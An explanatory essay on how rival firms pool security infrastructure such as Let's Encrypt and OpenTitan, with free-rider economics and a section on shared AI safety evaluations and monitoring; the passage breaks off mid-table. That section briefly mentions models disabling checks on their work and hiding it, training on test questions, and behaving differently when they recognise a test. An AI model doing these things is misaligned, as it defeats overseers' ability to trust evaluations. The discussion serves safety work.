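# How rival companies build shared open security infrastructure, and what it suggests for shared AI safety tools

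## What rivals share when they share security work

Rival companies sometimes build or pay for security technology together and let everyone use it, including competitors who paid nothing. The result is a shared component, which can be a design, program or service. Examples include the free certificates behind most encrypted websites and the small security chip inside some of Google's Chromebook laptops.

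A shared component can have a great many free riders, companies that use it without helping to pay for it. Let's Encrypt, the project that gives out the certificates, served 762 million websites in 2025, according to the annual report of its parent nonprofit, ISRG (2025). A little over 80 organisations sponsor ISRG, as reported in its *Public benefit Internet infrastructure is not a "one-and-done" project*. These sponsors pay even though they know that most users do not.

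AI companies now face a similar choice about the tools they use to test and monitor their models. Security projects such as Let's Encrypt are a natural place to look for precedents, but understanding them requires some technical terms.

### The vocabulary

A laptop runs many layers of software, and each layer starts the one above it. An antivirus program cannot reliably check the start-up code beneath it, because that code was already running when the antivirus loaded. If someone at a repair shop has replaced the start-up code, everything that loads afterwards depends on the replacement. The usual remedy is to start from a root of trust, a very small piece of hardware that an attacker cannot easily rewrite and that the device relies on to check that all its other code is genuine. When the owner presses the power button, the root of trust checks a digital signature on the first piece of start-up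 code, that code checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) describes the root of trust as the foundation for every other security property of the device.

The same hardware can give outsiders evidence of which code a device is running. A hospital that rents a server in another company's data centre may want to check that the server is running the promised software before sending it patient records. As the code loads, the root of trust records a short cryptographic fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key unique to that chip. The hospital's software then compares this fingerprint with the one it expected. A device's signed statement about which code it is running is called an attestation.

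A certificate authority deals with a different problem, which is knowing who is at the other end of a connection. Someone who types a bank's address into a browser on a café's wireless network cannot tell whether the reply comes from the bank or from a person at the next table. The bank's server therefore presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the server's encryption key to the bank's domain name. The certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. For the most common kind of certificate, this is the only check. A fraudster who registers a lookalike address can get a valid certificate for it, and *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), the founders' account of the project, lists phishing among the problems the project has not solved.

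An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute a work, and often grants patent permissions too. It works like a bakery printing its bread recipe in the window with a note that anyone, including the bakery across the street, may bake from it, alter it and sell the loaves. If the first bakery holds a patent on its way of proving the dough, then under a licence with patent permissions it also agrees not to sue its rival for using that method. Apache 2.0, which covers both of the chip designs discussed here, is an open-source licence with patent permissions.

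The licence settles who may use the work, but not who owns the project's name, holds its passwords or calls its meetings. Rivals are reluctant to leave those things with one another, so they entrust them to a steward, an organisation, usually a nonprofit, that holds the project's name, accounts and rules on behalf of its participants. lowRISC, a nonprofit that grew out of the University of Cambridge, is the steward of the OpenTitan chip design. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* lists its duties, which include maintaining the legal framework, running the governing board and technical committee, and keeping up the quality of the design.

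Stewards often also control a conformance mark, a trademark that a product may carry only after it has passed the project's checks. An open licence lets anyone change the work, so somebody could ship a broken version under the original name, and the mark guards against this. lowRISC owns the OpenTitan trademark, and OpenTitan's trademark policy allows only members to use it, on conditions meant to guarantee that their chips conform.

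### Four things to pool

Rival companies can share a running service, a design, a standard with its conformance checks, or money for upkeep. These differ in what costs remain and how much work participants must still do on their own.

A running service has continuing costs. Aas and colleagues point out that a certificate authority needs round-the-clock staff, physically protected servers and regular audits. If the money ran out, websites would soon be left with expired certificates. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues free certificates automatically, opened to the public in December 2015 under the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a nonprofit its founders set up to run it. At that time, the five largest commercial authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain.

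A chip design is expensive to get right but costs almost nothing to copy. Each company can take the files and make its own product from them, or pay somebody else to do so. OpenTitan, which Google started with lowRISC and other partners in 2018, is an open design for a root-of-trust chip, and the first laptops containing one went on sale in early 2026. Google says companies can buy the chip from a commercial partner or manufacture it themselves. The licence allows both, but the choice is narrower in practice. lowRISC notes that the existing chips are not sold on the open market, and that anyone making a new one still needs memory blocks, analogue circuits and other pieces that chipmakers and factories keep proprietary. The partners have pooled the chip's logic and a great deal of testing, but these fall short of a finished product.

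A standard is useful because everyone follows the same one. A cloud company may fill its data centres with processors, network cards and drives from many suppliers. If each has its own root of trust, the cloud company has to learn, test and check each one separately. To avoid this, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia designed Caliptra, a root-of-trust block that sits inside a larger data-centre chip. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, announced it with a colleague in 2022. CHIPS Alliance (2024), which publishes the specification and the code, keeps the scope "deliberately minimalistic" so that companies can agree on it, and asks adopters to use the code without modification. A manufacturer that wants to advertise its product as using Caliptra must first complete a trademark audit, according to *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, from the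 test-equipment company Keysight.

Rival companies pool money to maintain open-source software that already exists. Thousands of open-source programs are used in commercial products. Their maintainers, who review proposed changes and repair faults, often have no commercial tie to the companies that depend on them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the Alpha-Omega fund, both part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, collect money from large technology companies and spend it on the security of such programs. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for the two to manage. The need is growing because AI has made it much faster to find flaws. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation secures $12.5 million to strengthen open source security* describes maintainers facing an unprecedented influx of reported problems.

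This sorting is based on what participants mainly rely on, and no project fits its category perfectly. Let's Encrypt also wrote a protocol for requesting certificates automatically, which became an internet standard that other authorities can use. OpenTitan has a conformance mark as well as a design, and Caliptra has a design as well as a standard. The projects also support one another. Google reports that engineers are adapting parts of OpenTitan for Caliptra. OpenSSF is among the bodies that have given ISRG a grant.

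### Rivals, customers and suppliers

"Rivals" is a loose word for the companies involved. Some compete directly, while others are in the same project because one sells to the other, which creates different forms of pressure.

Let's Encrypt has had support both from companies that compete with each other and from companies that compete with it. Its early sponsors included Google and Mozilla, which make competing browsers, and OVHcloud, SiteGround and Hostpoint, which all sell web hosting. Let's Encrypt supplies certificates to hosting companies, and by 2019 around 200 of them had built those certificates into their services. Its own competitors are the authorities that charge for certificates, and some of them have helped it. IdenTrust, a commercial authority, was an early sponsor. Sectigo, which in 2019 charged $92 a year for the sort of certificate that Let's Encrypt gives away, paid for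 Let's Encrypt to build and run a public log of issued certificates, according to a press release carried by Digital Media Net. Chrome and Apple's software accept only certificates that have been entered in such logs, so Sectigo needed working logs too. Amazon is also a certificate authority, and one of ISRG's directors comes from its cloud business, Amazon Web Services.

OpenTitan looks more like a supply chain. Google wants security chips for its laptops and data centres, and Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chipmaker, produces them. But the nine members named in lowRISC's *OpenTitan Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project* (2024) include one pair of plain competitors, the disk-drive makers Seagate and Western Digital. Nuvoton and Realtek may become a second pair. Realtek, a chip company, joined in June 2026 to develop its own standalone root-of-trust chips, according to lowRISC's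 *Realtek joins OpenTitan coalition to develop discrete hardware root of trust devices* (2026), and Nuvoton already makes a chip of that type from the same design. Nuvoton may not welcome the competition. Google has less to fear, since it sees the chance of having several reliable suppliers as an advantage of an open design.

The companies in Caliptra compete at two levels, as chip suppliers and as their customers. AMD and Nvidia compete to sell AI processors. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta agreed to a multibillion-dollar purchase from AMD only days after committing to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. Google and Microsoft compete to rent out computing power, and both buy from Nvidia. Customers that large can require their suppliers to adopt a standard. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, which drew on conversations with a few engineers at the 2022 launch, predicted that Microsoft and Google would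 demand a Caliptra-based root of trust in every processor, networking chip and storage controller supplied to their data centres. The evidence for this forecast was thin, but it shows how a standard can spread even if some suppliers aren't keen on it. Competitors that don't buy from each other can't apply this pressure, so each has to want the component for its own reasons.

The $12.5 million for open-source upkeep came from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and Google DeepMind to Google, so the seven names represent five corporate groups. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell competing AI models, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft run competing clouds whose large customers include AI developers.

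### From security tools to AI safety tools

The leading AI companies therefore already jointly fund the upkeep of ordinary software. Two kinds of tool are much more closely related to their own products.

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves as intended, for example whether it deceives or sabotages. A tester might ask a model to repair a faulty program, leave it an easy way to switch off the checks on its work, and record whether it does so and whether it admits this afterwards. A monitoring tool is software that watches an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions in use and flags harmful or unintended ones. If a bank lets an AI agent work on its systems, a monitoring tool might check each command the agent issues and alert staff when one would copy customer records to an outside address. An evaluation runs under conditions the tester has arranged, whereas a monitoring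 tool has to handle whatever comes up in real use.

AI companies could plausibly pool safety tools as other companies have pooled certificates and chip designs. Developers could write evaluation software together and publish it under an open-source licence, much as OpenTitan's partners did with their chip. They could also agree on a set of tests and the conditions for claiming to have passed, an arrangement closer to Caliptra. A steward could run a service through which companies warn each other of incidents their monitoring tools detect, and a fund could pay the maintainers of widely used testing software that nobody owns.

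The conditions for sharing AI safety tools are different, however. A certificate protects a website just as well after a competitor has read the code that issued it, but a published test of an AI model may lose value. A developer can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model may then pass without behaving any better elsewhere. Models can also recognise that they are probably being tested (evaluation awareness) and act differently as a result. Monitoring is also difficult because the material a tool inspects often belongs to a customer who never agreed to share it with the developer's competitors.

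The precedents are also a biased sample. Let's Encrypt, OpenTitan, Caliptra and OpenSSF are all still going, which is a large part of why anyone has heard of them. When the first OpenTitan chips were ready, lowRISC's chief executive, Gavin Ferris, praised the partners for "succeeding where every other project has failed", and Aas and colleagues mention earlier proposals for securing every web server that came to nothing. Even if every surviving project had a nonprofit steward and a permissive licence, we would need to check whether the failed projects had them too before crediting either one. Features that both groups share can't explain why only one group survived.

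## Why a company pays for security that its rivals also get

Shared components have a free-rider problem: once someone publishes one, a company can use it whether or not it paid. Suppose twenty cloud companies would all benefit from a better security chip. If nineteen are already paying for one, the twentieth can use the design without paying. If they aren't, its money alone probably won't get the chip built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the same dilemma. All twenty companies can reason this way, so a chip they all want may never be built.

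### When one company will pay for everyone

The economist Mancur Olson pointed out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group can escape the free-rider problem if one member gains enough to cover the whole cost. If V is the gain to the whole group, F is the fraction of it that goes to one company, and C is the cost, then the company has reason to pay alone when F × V > C, or equivalently F > C/V.

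Suppose a flaw in a widely used program will cost an industry $100 million, and repairing it costs $20 million. A company that would bear 30% of the losses saves $30 million by spending $20 million, so it should make the repair even if nobody helps. A company that would bear 10% saves only $10 million and should not. If the larger company does pay, the smaller one saves its $10 million without spending anything. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The larger company will also tend to buy less security than the industry needs, because it stops when another dollar of spending saves it less than a dollar, even if that dollar would save its rivals much more.

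Often no company gains enough to pay alone. In a small group, members can see who is contributing and bargain over it, though Olson thought such a group might or might not succeed. Bargaining has costs, such as meetings and staff, that rise with the number of members. A group already organised for some other purpose has already met these costs, which may be one reason to house a new security fund inside an existing body like the Linux Foundation. In a very large group, nobody notices whether any one member pays. Olson argued that such a group needs "selective incentives", meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. *collective action* (Olson, 2008), a dictionary entry restating the theory, gives the example of doctors' and lawyers' associations, which offer their members publications, referrals and insurance.

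A company may also not want its rivals to benefit at all. Olson argued that this depends on what the group is after. When companies collude to keep prices high, every sale by one is a sale lost by another, so each would like fewer companies in the market. When the same companies lobby for a tax cut, one company's saving takes nothing from the others, so they welcome any help. A security component is like the tax cut as long as customers don't choose between products because of it.

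### How separate efforts combine

Olson's calculation doesn't show how the work of several companies combines into security. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied cases in which contributions don't simply add up, and *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applied the idea to computer systems. The paper compared three cases to the defence of a city. The strength of a single wall may depend on the builders' combined work. If the wall's height varies, the city's security depends on the lowest point, because attackers will climb over there. If there are several walls, one behind another, it depends only on the highest.

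| Case | Level of security, X | Security example | Whose incentives set the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | X = x₁ + x₂ + … | Companies searching the same program for flaws | The company with the most to gain relative to its costs |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …) | Devices from several suppliers on one network, any of which could let an attacker in | The company with the least to gain relative to its costs |
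| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, …) | Several teams designing a chip that everyone may copy | The company with the most to gain relative to its costs |

In Varian's model, each company chooses its effort x (x₁ for the first company, x₂ for the second, and so on) to maximise P(X) × v − c × x. P(X) is the chance that the system stays secure, v is what that is worth to the company, and c is the company's cost per unit of effort. Each company therefore has a target level of security, beyond which more effort costs it more than it gains.

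Suppose two companies search the same program for flaws. Company A wants 100 hours of searching in total and company B wants 60. If B starts by doing 60, A adds the missing 40. B now sees that A is doing 40 and cuts back to 20, so A goes up to 80. That is more than B wanted, so B stops, and A ends up doing all 100. This happens because each company responds sensibly to the other, even if B is neither lazy nor dishonest. The best-shot case also ends with one company paying.

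Now suppose A and B each supply a device to the same network, and an attacker needs to break only one. Effort by A can no longer replace effort by B. B won't spend more than 60 hours, so anything A spends beyond 60 is wasted. They could settle at any equal level up to 60, including zero if each expects little from the other. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) models this case as X = min(x), meaning that the shared level of protection equals the smallest contribution, and puts the likely outcome at the top of that range. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer) tested the theory in experiments where participants contributed in turn and found, as predicted, the least free riding in the weakest-link case and the most in the best-shot case.

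In the weakest-link case, A has a reason to help a competitor. A gains nothing from more work on its own device, but it would gain if B's device became cheaper to secure, because B would then choose a higher level of security. A free, ready-made root of trust can lower B's cost. A is better off even if B never pays towards it, because B's use of the component is part of what A was paying for.

Real projects mix the cases, as Varian notes. Designing a root of trust is close to best shot, because everyone can copy the best design. Checking it for flaws is closer to total effort. Installing it in every device in a data centre is a weakest-link problem. A company could reasonably free ride on the design but would still have to install it properly itself.

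### Four firms and one component

A small example shows how much each of these pressures is worth. Four firms each value a component at $15 million. Any of them can build one alone for $12 million, for a gain of $3 million. A joint project costs $20 million to build, because the design has to suit four product lines, and each paying firm spends another $1 million on meetings and lawyers. If all four pay, each spends 20/4 + 1 = $6 million and gains $9 million.

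| Firms paying | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 9 | none |
| 3 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 15 |
| 2 | 11 | 4 | 15 |

A firm that builds alone might be the only one to have the component, and so earn some extra profit, E. Building alone then yields 3 + E and sharing yields 9, so sharing is better only if E is below 6. A firm that expects 8 million in extra profit from being the only one with a secure product should keep the work to itself. But it should also consider how long that advantage would last, because each rival can gain 3 by building its own component.

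Suppose E is low and the project goes ahead, but one firm then stops paying and keeps using the component. Its gain rises from 9 to 15. The other three now pay about 7.7 each and still gain about 7.3, compared with the 3 they would gain by building separately. Closing the project to punish the free rider would hurt them too, so a threat to close it isn't very convincing.

The fourth firm will keep paying only if membership gives it something that free riders don't get. If that extra benefit is worth S, the firm stays when 9 + S > 15, so S has to be more than 6. The limit on E is also 6, but only by coincidence. E has to be less than the cost of building alone minus the firm's share of the joint cost, while S has to be more than that share. If building alone cost 14, sharing would be better for any E below 8, but S would still have to be more than 6.

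Departures make the problem worse until only two payers are left, because the remaining firms each pay more. With three payers, a seat must be worth more than 7.7 to keep any one of them paying. With two, if either leaves, the other won't spend 20 on something worth 15, so the project ends. The firm that left then has to build its own for a gain of 3, compared with 4 if it had stayed. The project can therefore survive with two payers and two free riders even if a seat is worth nothing, though each firm would much rather be a free rider.

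The example assumes four identical firms, which simplifies the arithmetic but is a little unrealistic. Suppose one firm needs the version that suits all four product lines, perhaps because it buys from the other three, and values that version at 40. The cheaper solo version is no use to it, so it would gain 19 by funding the whole joint project itself, as in Olson's case of the large company. The project would then go ahead even if the other three paid nothing.

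### Giving away what helps the main product sell

The condition on E is easiest to meet when companies make their money from other products. Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, argue that companies support open-source software because it raises demand for something else they sell. Hewlett-Packard, for example, released a piece of its own software to help programmers get Linux running on its processors. Lerner and Tirole compare this to giving away a razor to sell blades. Releasing a product makes sense if the added profit on the related product is greater than the profit lost by no longer selling the released one. The incentive is strongest for a company that is too small to compete in the released product's market or has fallen behind in it.

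Security components often meet this test. A cloud company sells computing time and a laptop maker sells laptops, so neither loses much if a competitor has an equally good root of trust. lowRISC similarly argues for sharing processor designs because the processor is not what sets most chips apart, and engineers should spend their time on features that do. lowRISC has an interest in this argument, since it develops open designs. The argument is also weaker for a company that mainly sells security chips or certificates, because a free version competes directly with its product.

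Direct rivals can have a reason to share a technology even when it matters to both of their products. Henkel (2006), in *The Jukebox Mode of Innovation*, looked at companies that adapt Linux for use inside devices and publish their changes. In Henkel's model, two competitors need the same two technologies but value them differently, as when one cares more about networking and the other about storage. Each can then publish its work on the technology it values more and benefit from its rival's work on the other, without making their products identical.

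These accounts explain why a company might want a component to be freely available, but not why it should be the one to pay. Lerner and Tirole recognise the problem and expect corporate subsidies to stay limited unless the companies that benefit form a consortium.

### What a seat is worth

Control over a project's future is probably the best-documented benefit of a seat. For example, Meta developed PyTorch, the software framework that most AI researchers use to build and train neural networks, and published it under an open-source licence but kept control of its direction. In September 2022 it handed the project to a foundation run under the Linux Foundation, with a board that also included Nvidia, AMD and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anyone could already use the code, but the handover gave the other companies on the board a say in its direction.

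Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, used the handover to measure how much control matters to outsiders. They collected the records of 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023, including 964 employees of 72 outside companies. They compared changes in contributions across groups, using occasional individual contributors as the baseline in some tests and contributors to TensorFlow, a competing framework controlled by Google, in others. Participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher.

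Chip makers accounted for the increase, while application developers and cloud providers contributed at the same rate as before. Yue and Nagle argue that a chip maker has to write code specifically to make PyTorch run on its processors, and that this work loses its value if whoever controls PyTorch drops support for them, a danger economists call hold-up. An application developer relies only on PyTorch's general features, which the licence allows it to keep using. Meta, whose employees had made over 70% of the changes to the code, participated more at first and then much less. Yue and Nagle warn that sharing control can therefore reduce the total work done on a project.

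The study covers only one project, and some companies may have known about the plan months before the announcement. Nagle's research group also receives funding from the Linux Foundation, although according to the paper the foundation had no part in the analysis. The more important limitation for the example above is that the study counts code contributions rather than fees, so it can't be used to tell whether a seat is worth 6 million or 600,000. It does suggest that a seat should be valued most by a company that builds its own chips around a shared security design, because that company has a good deal to lose if the design changes in the wrong direction. A website that uses a free certificate has little reason to pay for a vote, because it can switch to another authority.

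Learning about changes early may also be valuable, particularly in hardware. lowRISC notes that updating hardware already in customers' hands is prohibitively expensive. A chip maker on the technical committee can learn about a coming change while it can still alter its own design, whereas a free rider might find out after sending its design to the factory. This advantage is smaller if the project discusses every change in public, because an outside company with a good engineer can follow the same discussions.

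That engineer's skill is a benefit in itself. Nagle's *Learning by Contributing* (2018) compared companies that pay employees to contribute to open-source software with companies that only use it. Because better-run companies may be more likely to contribute, it matched similar companies and followed them over time. It found that contributors got up to 100% more productive value from the software than free riders did, but an earlier conference version of the study put the advantage at 11%. In the example, where the component is worth 15 and a seat costs 6, an 11% advantage would be worth only about 1.7. Expertise alone would justify the seat only if the advantage were at least 40%. A sponsor that sends only money also learns very little, which is one argument for asking members for staff as well, as OpenTitan does.

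*Profitability of Open-Source Software Product Development* (2026), a larger and more recent study, followed 977 American technology companies from 2001 to 2025. Gross margins rose by an average of 4% to 5% at those that developed products openly on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, compared with those that didn't. Several statistical methods gave similar results. But in the August 2026 preprint, the gain comes from labour productivity, and this benefit becomes clearly positive only when volunteers supply more than about 35% of the development activity.

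Many projects shared between companies have far fewer volunteers. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) cites research showing that companies write, on average, over 90% of the code in each version of OpenStack, a program for running clouds. A joint security chip will probably depend at least as much on paid engineers, since few people design chips in their spare time. Members of such a project are mostly sharing costs with each other rather than receiving free work from outside, so the margins in the 2026 study are weak evidence that it will pay for itself.

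### Reputation and rivalry

Companies may also sponsor security projects because it makes them look responsible, or because a free product hurts a competitor that charges for one. Lerner and Tirole mention public relations as a motive, and observe that Sun, which then made computers and operating systems, might benefit if open-source software weakened Microsoft. They also suggest that a dominant competitor can help a project by giving its members a common goal, although they say this rests on "very casual observation".

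Wanting to weaken a competitor doesn't solve the free-rider problem. If a free component weakens a dominant seller, all of that seller's other competitors benefit, including those that paid nothing, so each would prefer that someone else fund it. The motive can make the component more valuable to the group, but it doesn't make paying for a seat more valuable than using the component for free. A company with enough at stake may still pay for the component alone.

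Reputation is different because it can go only to those who pay, which makes it one of Olson's selective incentives. In the example it is part of S. But a theory that counts every possible motive as part of the value of a seat can't be proved wrong, so the motives need to predict different behaviour. After the PyTorch handover, only the chip makers, whose products depended on decisions about the code, contributed more. If companies contributed mainly to look good, the handover should have affected cloud providers about as much, since they also had seats on the new board and a share of the publicity.

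That evidence concerns engineers' work, and reputation may explain more of the funding. A cloud provider could have joined the PyTorch board and paid its fees for the publicity, without changing what its engineers worked on, and the records that Yue and Nagle studied would look the same.

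## Let's Encrypt: a nonprofit that issues free web certificates

In 2015, most people who wanted to encrypt a website had to buy a certificate. The average price was $178 a year, and the five largest sellers charged from $69 at GoDaddy to $399 at Symantec for products that browsers treated identically. A wildcard certificate, which covers every subdomain of a site, averaged $766. According to Aas and colleagues, Symantec also charged $597 a year more for a certificate with a newer type of key. One authority, StartCom, gave certificates away for non-commercial use but charged to cancel them, which caused trouble when a software flaw called Heartbleed forced many sites to cancel theirs.

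After choosing a certificate, the site's administrator had to generate a key, prove control of the domain, sometimes wait for days, and edit the server's settings by hand. Installation alone often took over an hour. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates were correctly configured, and about a fifth of certificates expired before anyone renewed them. In 2015, between 55% and 70% of page loads were still unencrypted, so whoever ran the network, such as a café or an internet provider, could read or alter the page.

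### Two groups and one nonprofit

Two groups had been working on this separately since 2012. One group, led by Alex Halderman at the University of Michigan and Peter Eckersley at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was designing a way to issue and renew certificates automatically. The other, led by Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla at Mozilla, was planning a free certificate authority. The groups heard of each other's work, then joined forces and founded ISRG in May 2013.

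The founders chose a nonprofit because it would have no owners or profit motive, would have to be fairly open about its affairs, and would have a duty to serve the public. They expected this to keep the service stable and trustworthy over the long term. The lack of owners also matters to rival sponsors, since none of them can buy a controlling stake and start charging the others.

ISRG's early supporters gave it a good deal of skilled labour as well as money. Engineers at Mozilla and EFF began the certificate authority's software, and engineers from Cisco and IdenTrust helped with its infrastructure. ISRG had no full-time staff for almost two years, until its first full-time employee joined in April 2015, eight months before the service opened to the public.

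### Issuing a certificate without a person

Let's Encrypt issues certificates through a protocol called ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment). Suppose a bookshop wants a certificate for its website. A program on its web server does the following:

1. It creates a pair of keys and registers the public one with Let's Encrypt. This account key identifies the bookshop in later requests.
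2. It sends an order listing the domain names that the certificate should cover.
3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random token and a choice of challenges, which are ways to prove control of the domain.
4. In the most common challenge, the program puts a file containing the token at a set address on the bookshop's website and reports that the file is ready.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. A stranger would not normally be able to put it there, so its presence is evidence that the applicant controls the site.
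6. The program sends a formal request with the key that the certificate should vouch for, and Let's Encrypt signs the certificate and returns it.

To renew a certificate, the program orders another one. Let's Encrypt made its certificates last 90 days, when other authorities offered a year or more, partly because few people would want to renew by hand every quarter. An applicant can also prove control of a domain by adding a record to the domain name system, the internet's address book. In one 90-day period in 2019, applicants completed 266 million challenges, 86% with the file method and 13% with the record method. Let's Encrypt's staff cannot issue a certificate by hand or make an exception.

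An automatic check prevents anyone from getting a certificate by deceiving staff over the phone, but a mistake in its design affects everyone. In early 2018 Franz Rosén found that one of the original challenges was unsafe on many shared servers, because one customer could pass it for another customer's domain. Let's Encrypt disabled the challenge immediately and later replaced it. Aas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can redirect internet traffic can still intercept the remaining challenges and answer them.

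The most common complaint about Let's Encrypt is that it gives certificates to phishing sites. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites were using encryption by 2019, and many had Let's Encrypt certificates. Some critics want certificate authorities to refuse these sites. The founders reply that an authority sees very little of what a site contains and can only accept or reject a whole domain, whereas a browser can block a single page. Let's Encrypt used to check applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites but has stopped.

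The reply is convincing for a site's content, because a fraudster could show an innocent page during the check and replace it a minute later. It is less convincing for lookalike names, which the authority can see in the certificate request. But software that rejects suspicious names would also reject some honest ones, and the fraudster could try another authority. Browser makers have since dealt with part of the problem by replacing the reassuring symbol on encrypted sites, which people could mistake for approval of the contents, with a warning on unencrypted ones.

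### Why it had to be both free and automatic

Earlier authorities had offered free certificates or some automation, but none had combined the two. Aas and colleagues argue that each depends on the other. An authority that gives away millions of certificates can't afford to have a person check each one. Automation is much less useful if certificates cost money, because a renewal can fail when a credit card expires, and a hosting company would have to pay for every customer's certificate or persuade each customer to buy one.

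Hosting companies were important because many sites without encryption were small, and their owners could not change the server's settings themselves. Once certificates were free, a host could turn on encryption for all its customers. Wix, a website builder, did this for nearly 4 million names. A single hosting group, which owned Bluehost and HostGator, accounted for 27% of the publicly reachable names with Let's Encrypt certificates.

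The cost per certificate is easy to estimate. Let's Encrypt issued 57.2 million certificates in December 2018 and January 2019, which is a rate of about 343 million a year. ISRG expected to spend $3.3 million in 2019, so each certificate cost

$3.3 million ÷ 343 million ≈ $0.01.

A site needs several 90-day certificates a year, so the cost per name is a fairer measure. Let's Encrypt's certificates covered 155 million names in January 2019, at about two cents each for the year. Neither cost figure includes donated services, which ISRG says cut its costs significantly. The $178 commercial price also covered sales, support and profit, so it doesn't show what a certificate cost to produce. Even so, at two cents a name, collecting a payment would have cost more than providing the service.

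### Borrowing trust from an existing authority

A certificate is useless if browsers don't recognise the authority that signed it. The companies behind the main browsers and operating systems each keep a list of trusted authorities, identified by keys called roots. A new authority can apply to join these lists, but then has to wait for the updated lists to reach people's devices. On Android phones this could take years, and some old devices never get updates.

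ISRG first tried to buy a root that devices already trusted. It estimated the price at $1 million to $8 million, depending on factors such as how many devices trusted the root and how soon it would expire. It made a few offers but never completed a purchase.

In October 2014 Let's Encrypt found another way to get browsers to accept its certificates. IdenTrust, an authority that Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft already trusted, agreed to "cross-sign" for it, using IdenTrust's own root to sign a certificate for Let's Encrypt's signing key. A browser that did not recognise Let's Encrypt could then follow the chain of signatures back to IdenTrust and accept the bookshop's certificate. Nobody had to update a browser first, unlike with DANE, a rival scheme that was hardly used. IdenTrust also provided secure data-centre space.

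IdenTrust's reasons for agreeing aren't obvious. In ISRG's *10 years* (2025), Aas recalls that the arrangement had no precedent and that the company had little reason to consider it. He says Let's Encrypt could not have launched its trusted service without the arrangement. IdenTrust also risked its reputation, since browser makers might have blamed it if its partner had been careless. Aas credits the company with understanding the project's aims. IdenTrust may also have been more willing because it was not among the five largest sellers of website certificates and so had less to lose from a free one. Let's Encrypt needed only one willing authority, so the others could not keep it out by refusing.

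All the major browser and operating-system makers had accepted ISRG's own root by August 2018. New certificate authorities still face the problem of old devices. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said in September 2026 that it would become a certificate authority. It has agreed to buy a root from GlobalSign, an existing authority, that devices have trusted since 2012, according to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare targets Q1 2027 for its first quantum-safe web certificates*. Cloudflare has not disclosed the price.

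### Who pays and who sits on the board

Akamai, Cisco, EFF and Mozilla made the first financial commitments in late 2014, which let ISRG buy equipment, sign hosting contracts and pay its first staff. In 2018 ISRG spent about $3.0 million. Corporate sponsors provided 83% of its funding that year, grants and major gifts 14%, and individuals 3%. About two-thirds of the budget went to staff, and ISRG had 13 staff by May 2019.

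Corporate sponsors now provide a smaller share of ISRG's income. ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* lists the sources for January to October 2025 as 40% sponsorships, 24% grants, 23% contributions, 9% a privacy service called Divvi Up, and 4% interest and dividends. The categories differ from those of 2018, and ISRG has taken on other projects, so the smaller share doesn't mean that companies are giving less. Let's Encrypt accounted for 50.8% of ISRG's spending in 2025.

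ISRG spent another 12.3% on "advancement", mainly fundraising, which is a cost of relying on voluntary support. Aas also thinks that the better the service works, the more people take it for granted, and that those people may not fund it. Large new needs can attract new funders. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026) reports that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is giving more than €1 million through 2027 for certificates that can withstand quantum computers. Meta became a sponsor at about the same time.

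The 2025 board had ten directors:

| Background | Directors |
|---|---|
| Companies | Richard Barnes (Cisco), Pascal Jaillon (OVHcloud), David Nalley (Amazon Web Services) |
| Mozilla | Vicky Chin |
| Advocacy and universities | Erica Portnoy (EFF), Alex Halderman (University of Michigan) |
| ISRG | Josh Aas |
| Independent | Christine Runnegar (chair), Jennifer Granick, Aanchal Gupta |

Companies held only four of the ten seats, even if Mozilla is counted as a company. Google, Apple and Microsoft, which make the most widely used browsers and operating systems, held none.

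Some critics still worry about the sponsors' influence. Broken by Design's *A PKI Rant* asks what would happen if Google demanded drastic changes to certificate rules while the main authority depended on Google's money. The question is reasonable, but browser makers can already impose rules without paying anybody. In 2019 Google proposed shorter certificate lifetimes at the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and authorities agree on common rules. *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, 2024) reports that all seven participating browser makers voted for the proposal, but it failed because only 35% of the authorities did. Apple then announced it would apply the limit anyway, and Mozilla and Google followed. An authority that loses its place on the browsers' lists loses its business, which is a much bigger threat than losing one sponsor. Sponsors'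 money could matter more for decisions that browser makers leave open, such as which projects ISRG takes on next.

### How much of the change was due to Let's Encrypt

Aas and colleagues measured the project's effects up to 2019 using its own records, internet scans, public logs of issued certificates and data from Firefox. In January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 57% of all valid certificates that browsers trusted. The share of Chrome page loads that used encryption had roughly doubled in four years, to between 72% and 95% depending on the type of device.

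The study also followed about 141,000 websites that were among the million most popular in each of five snapshots from 2015 to 2019.

| Certificate used by the site | 2015 | January 2019 |
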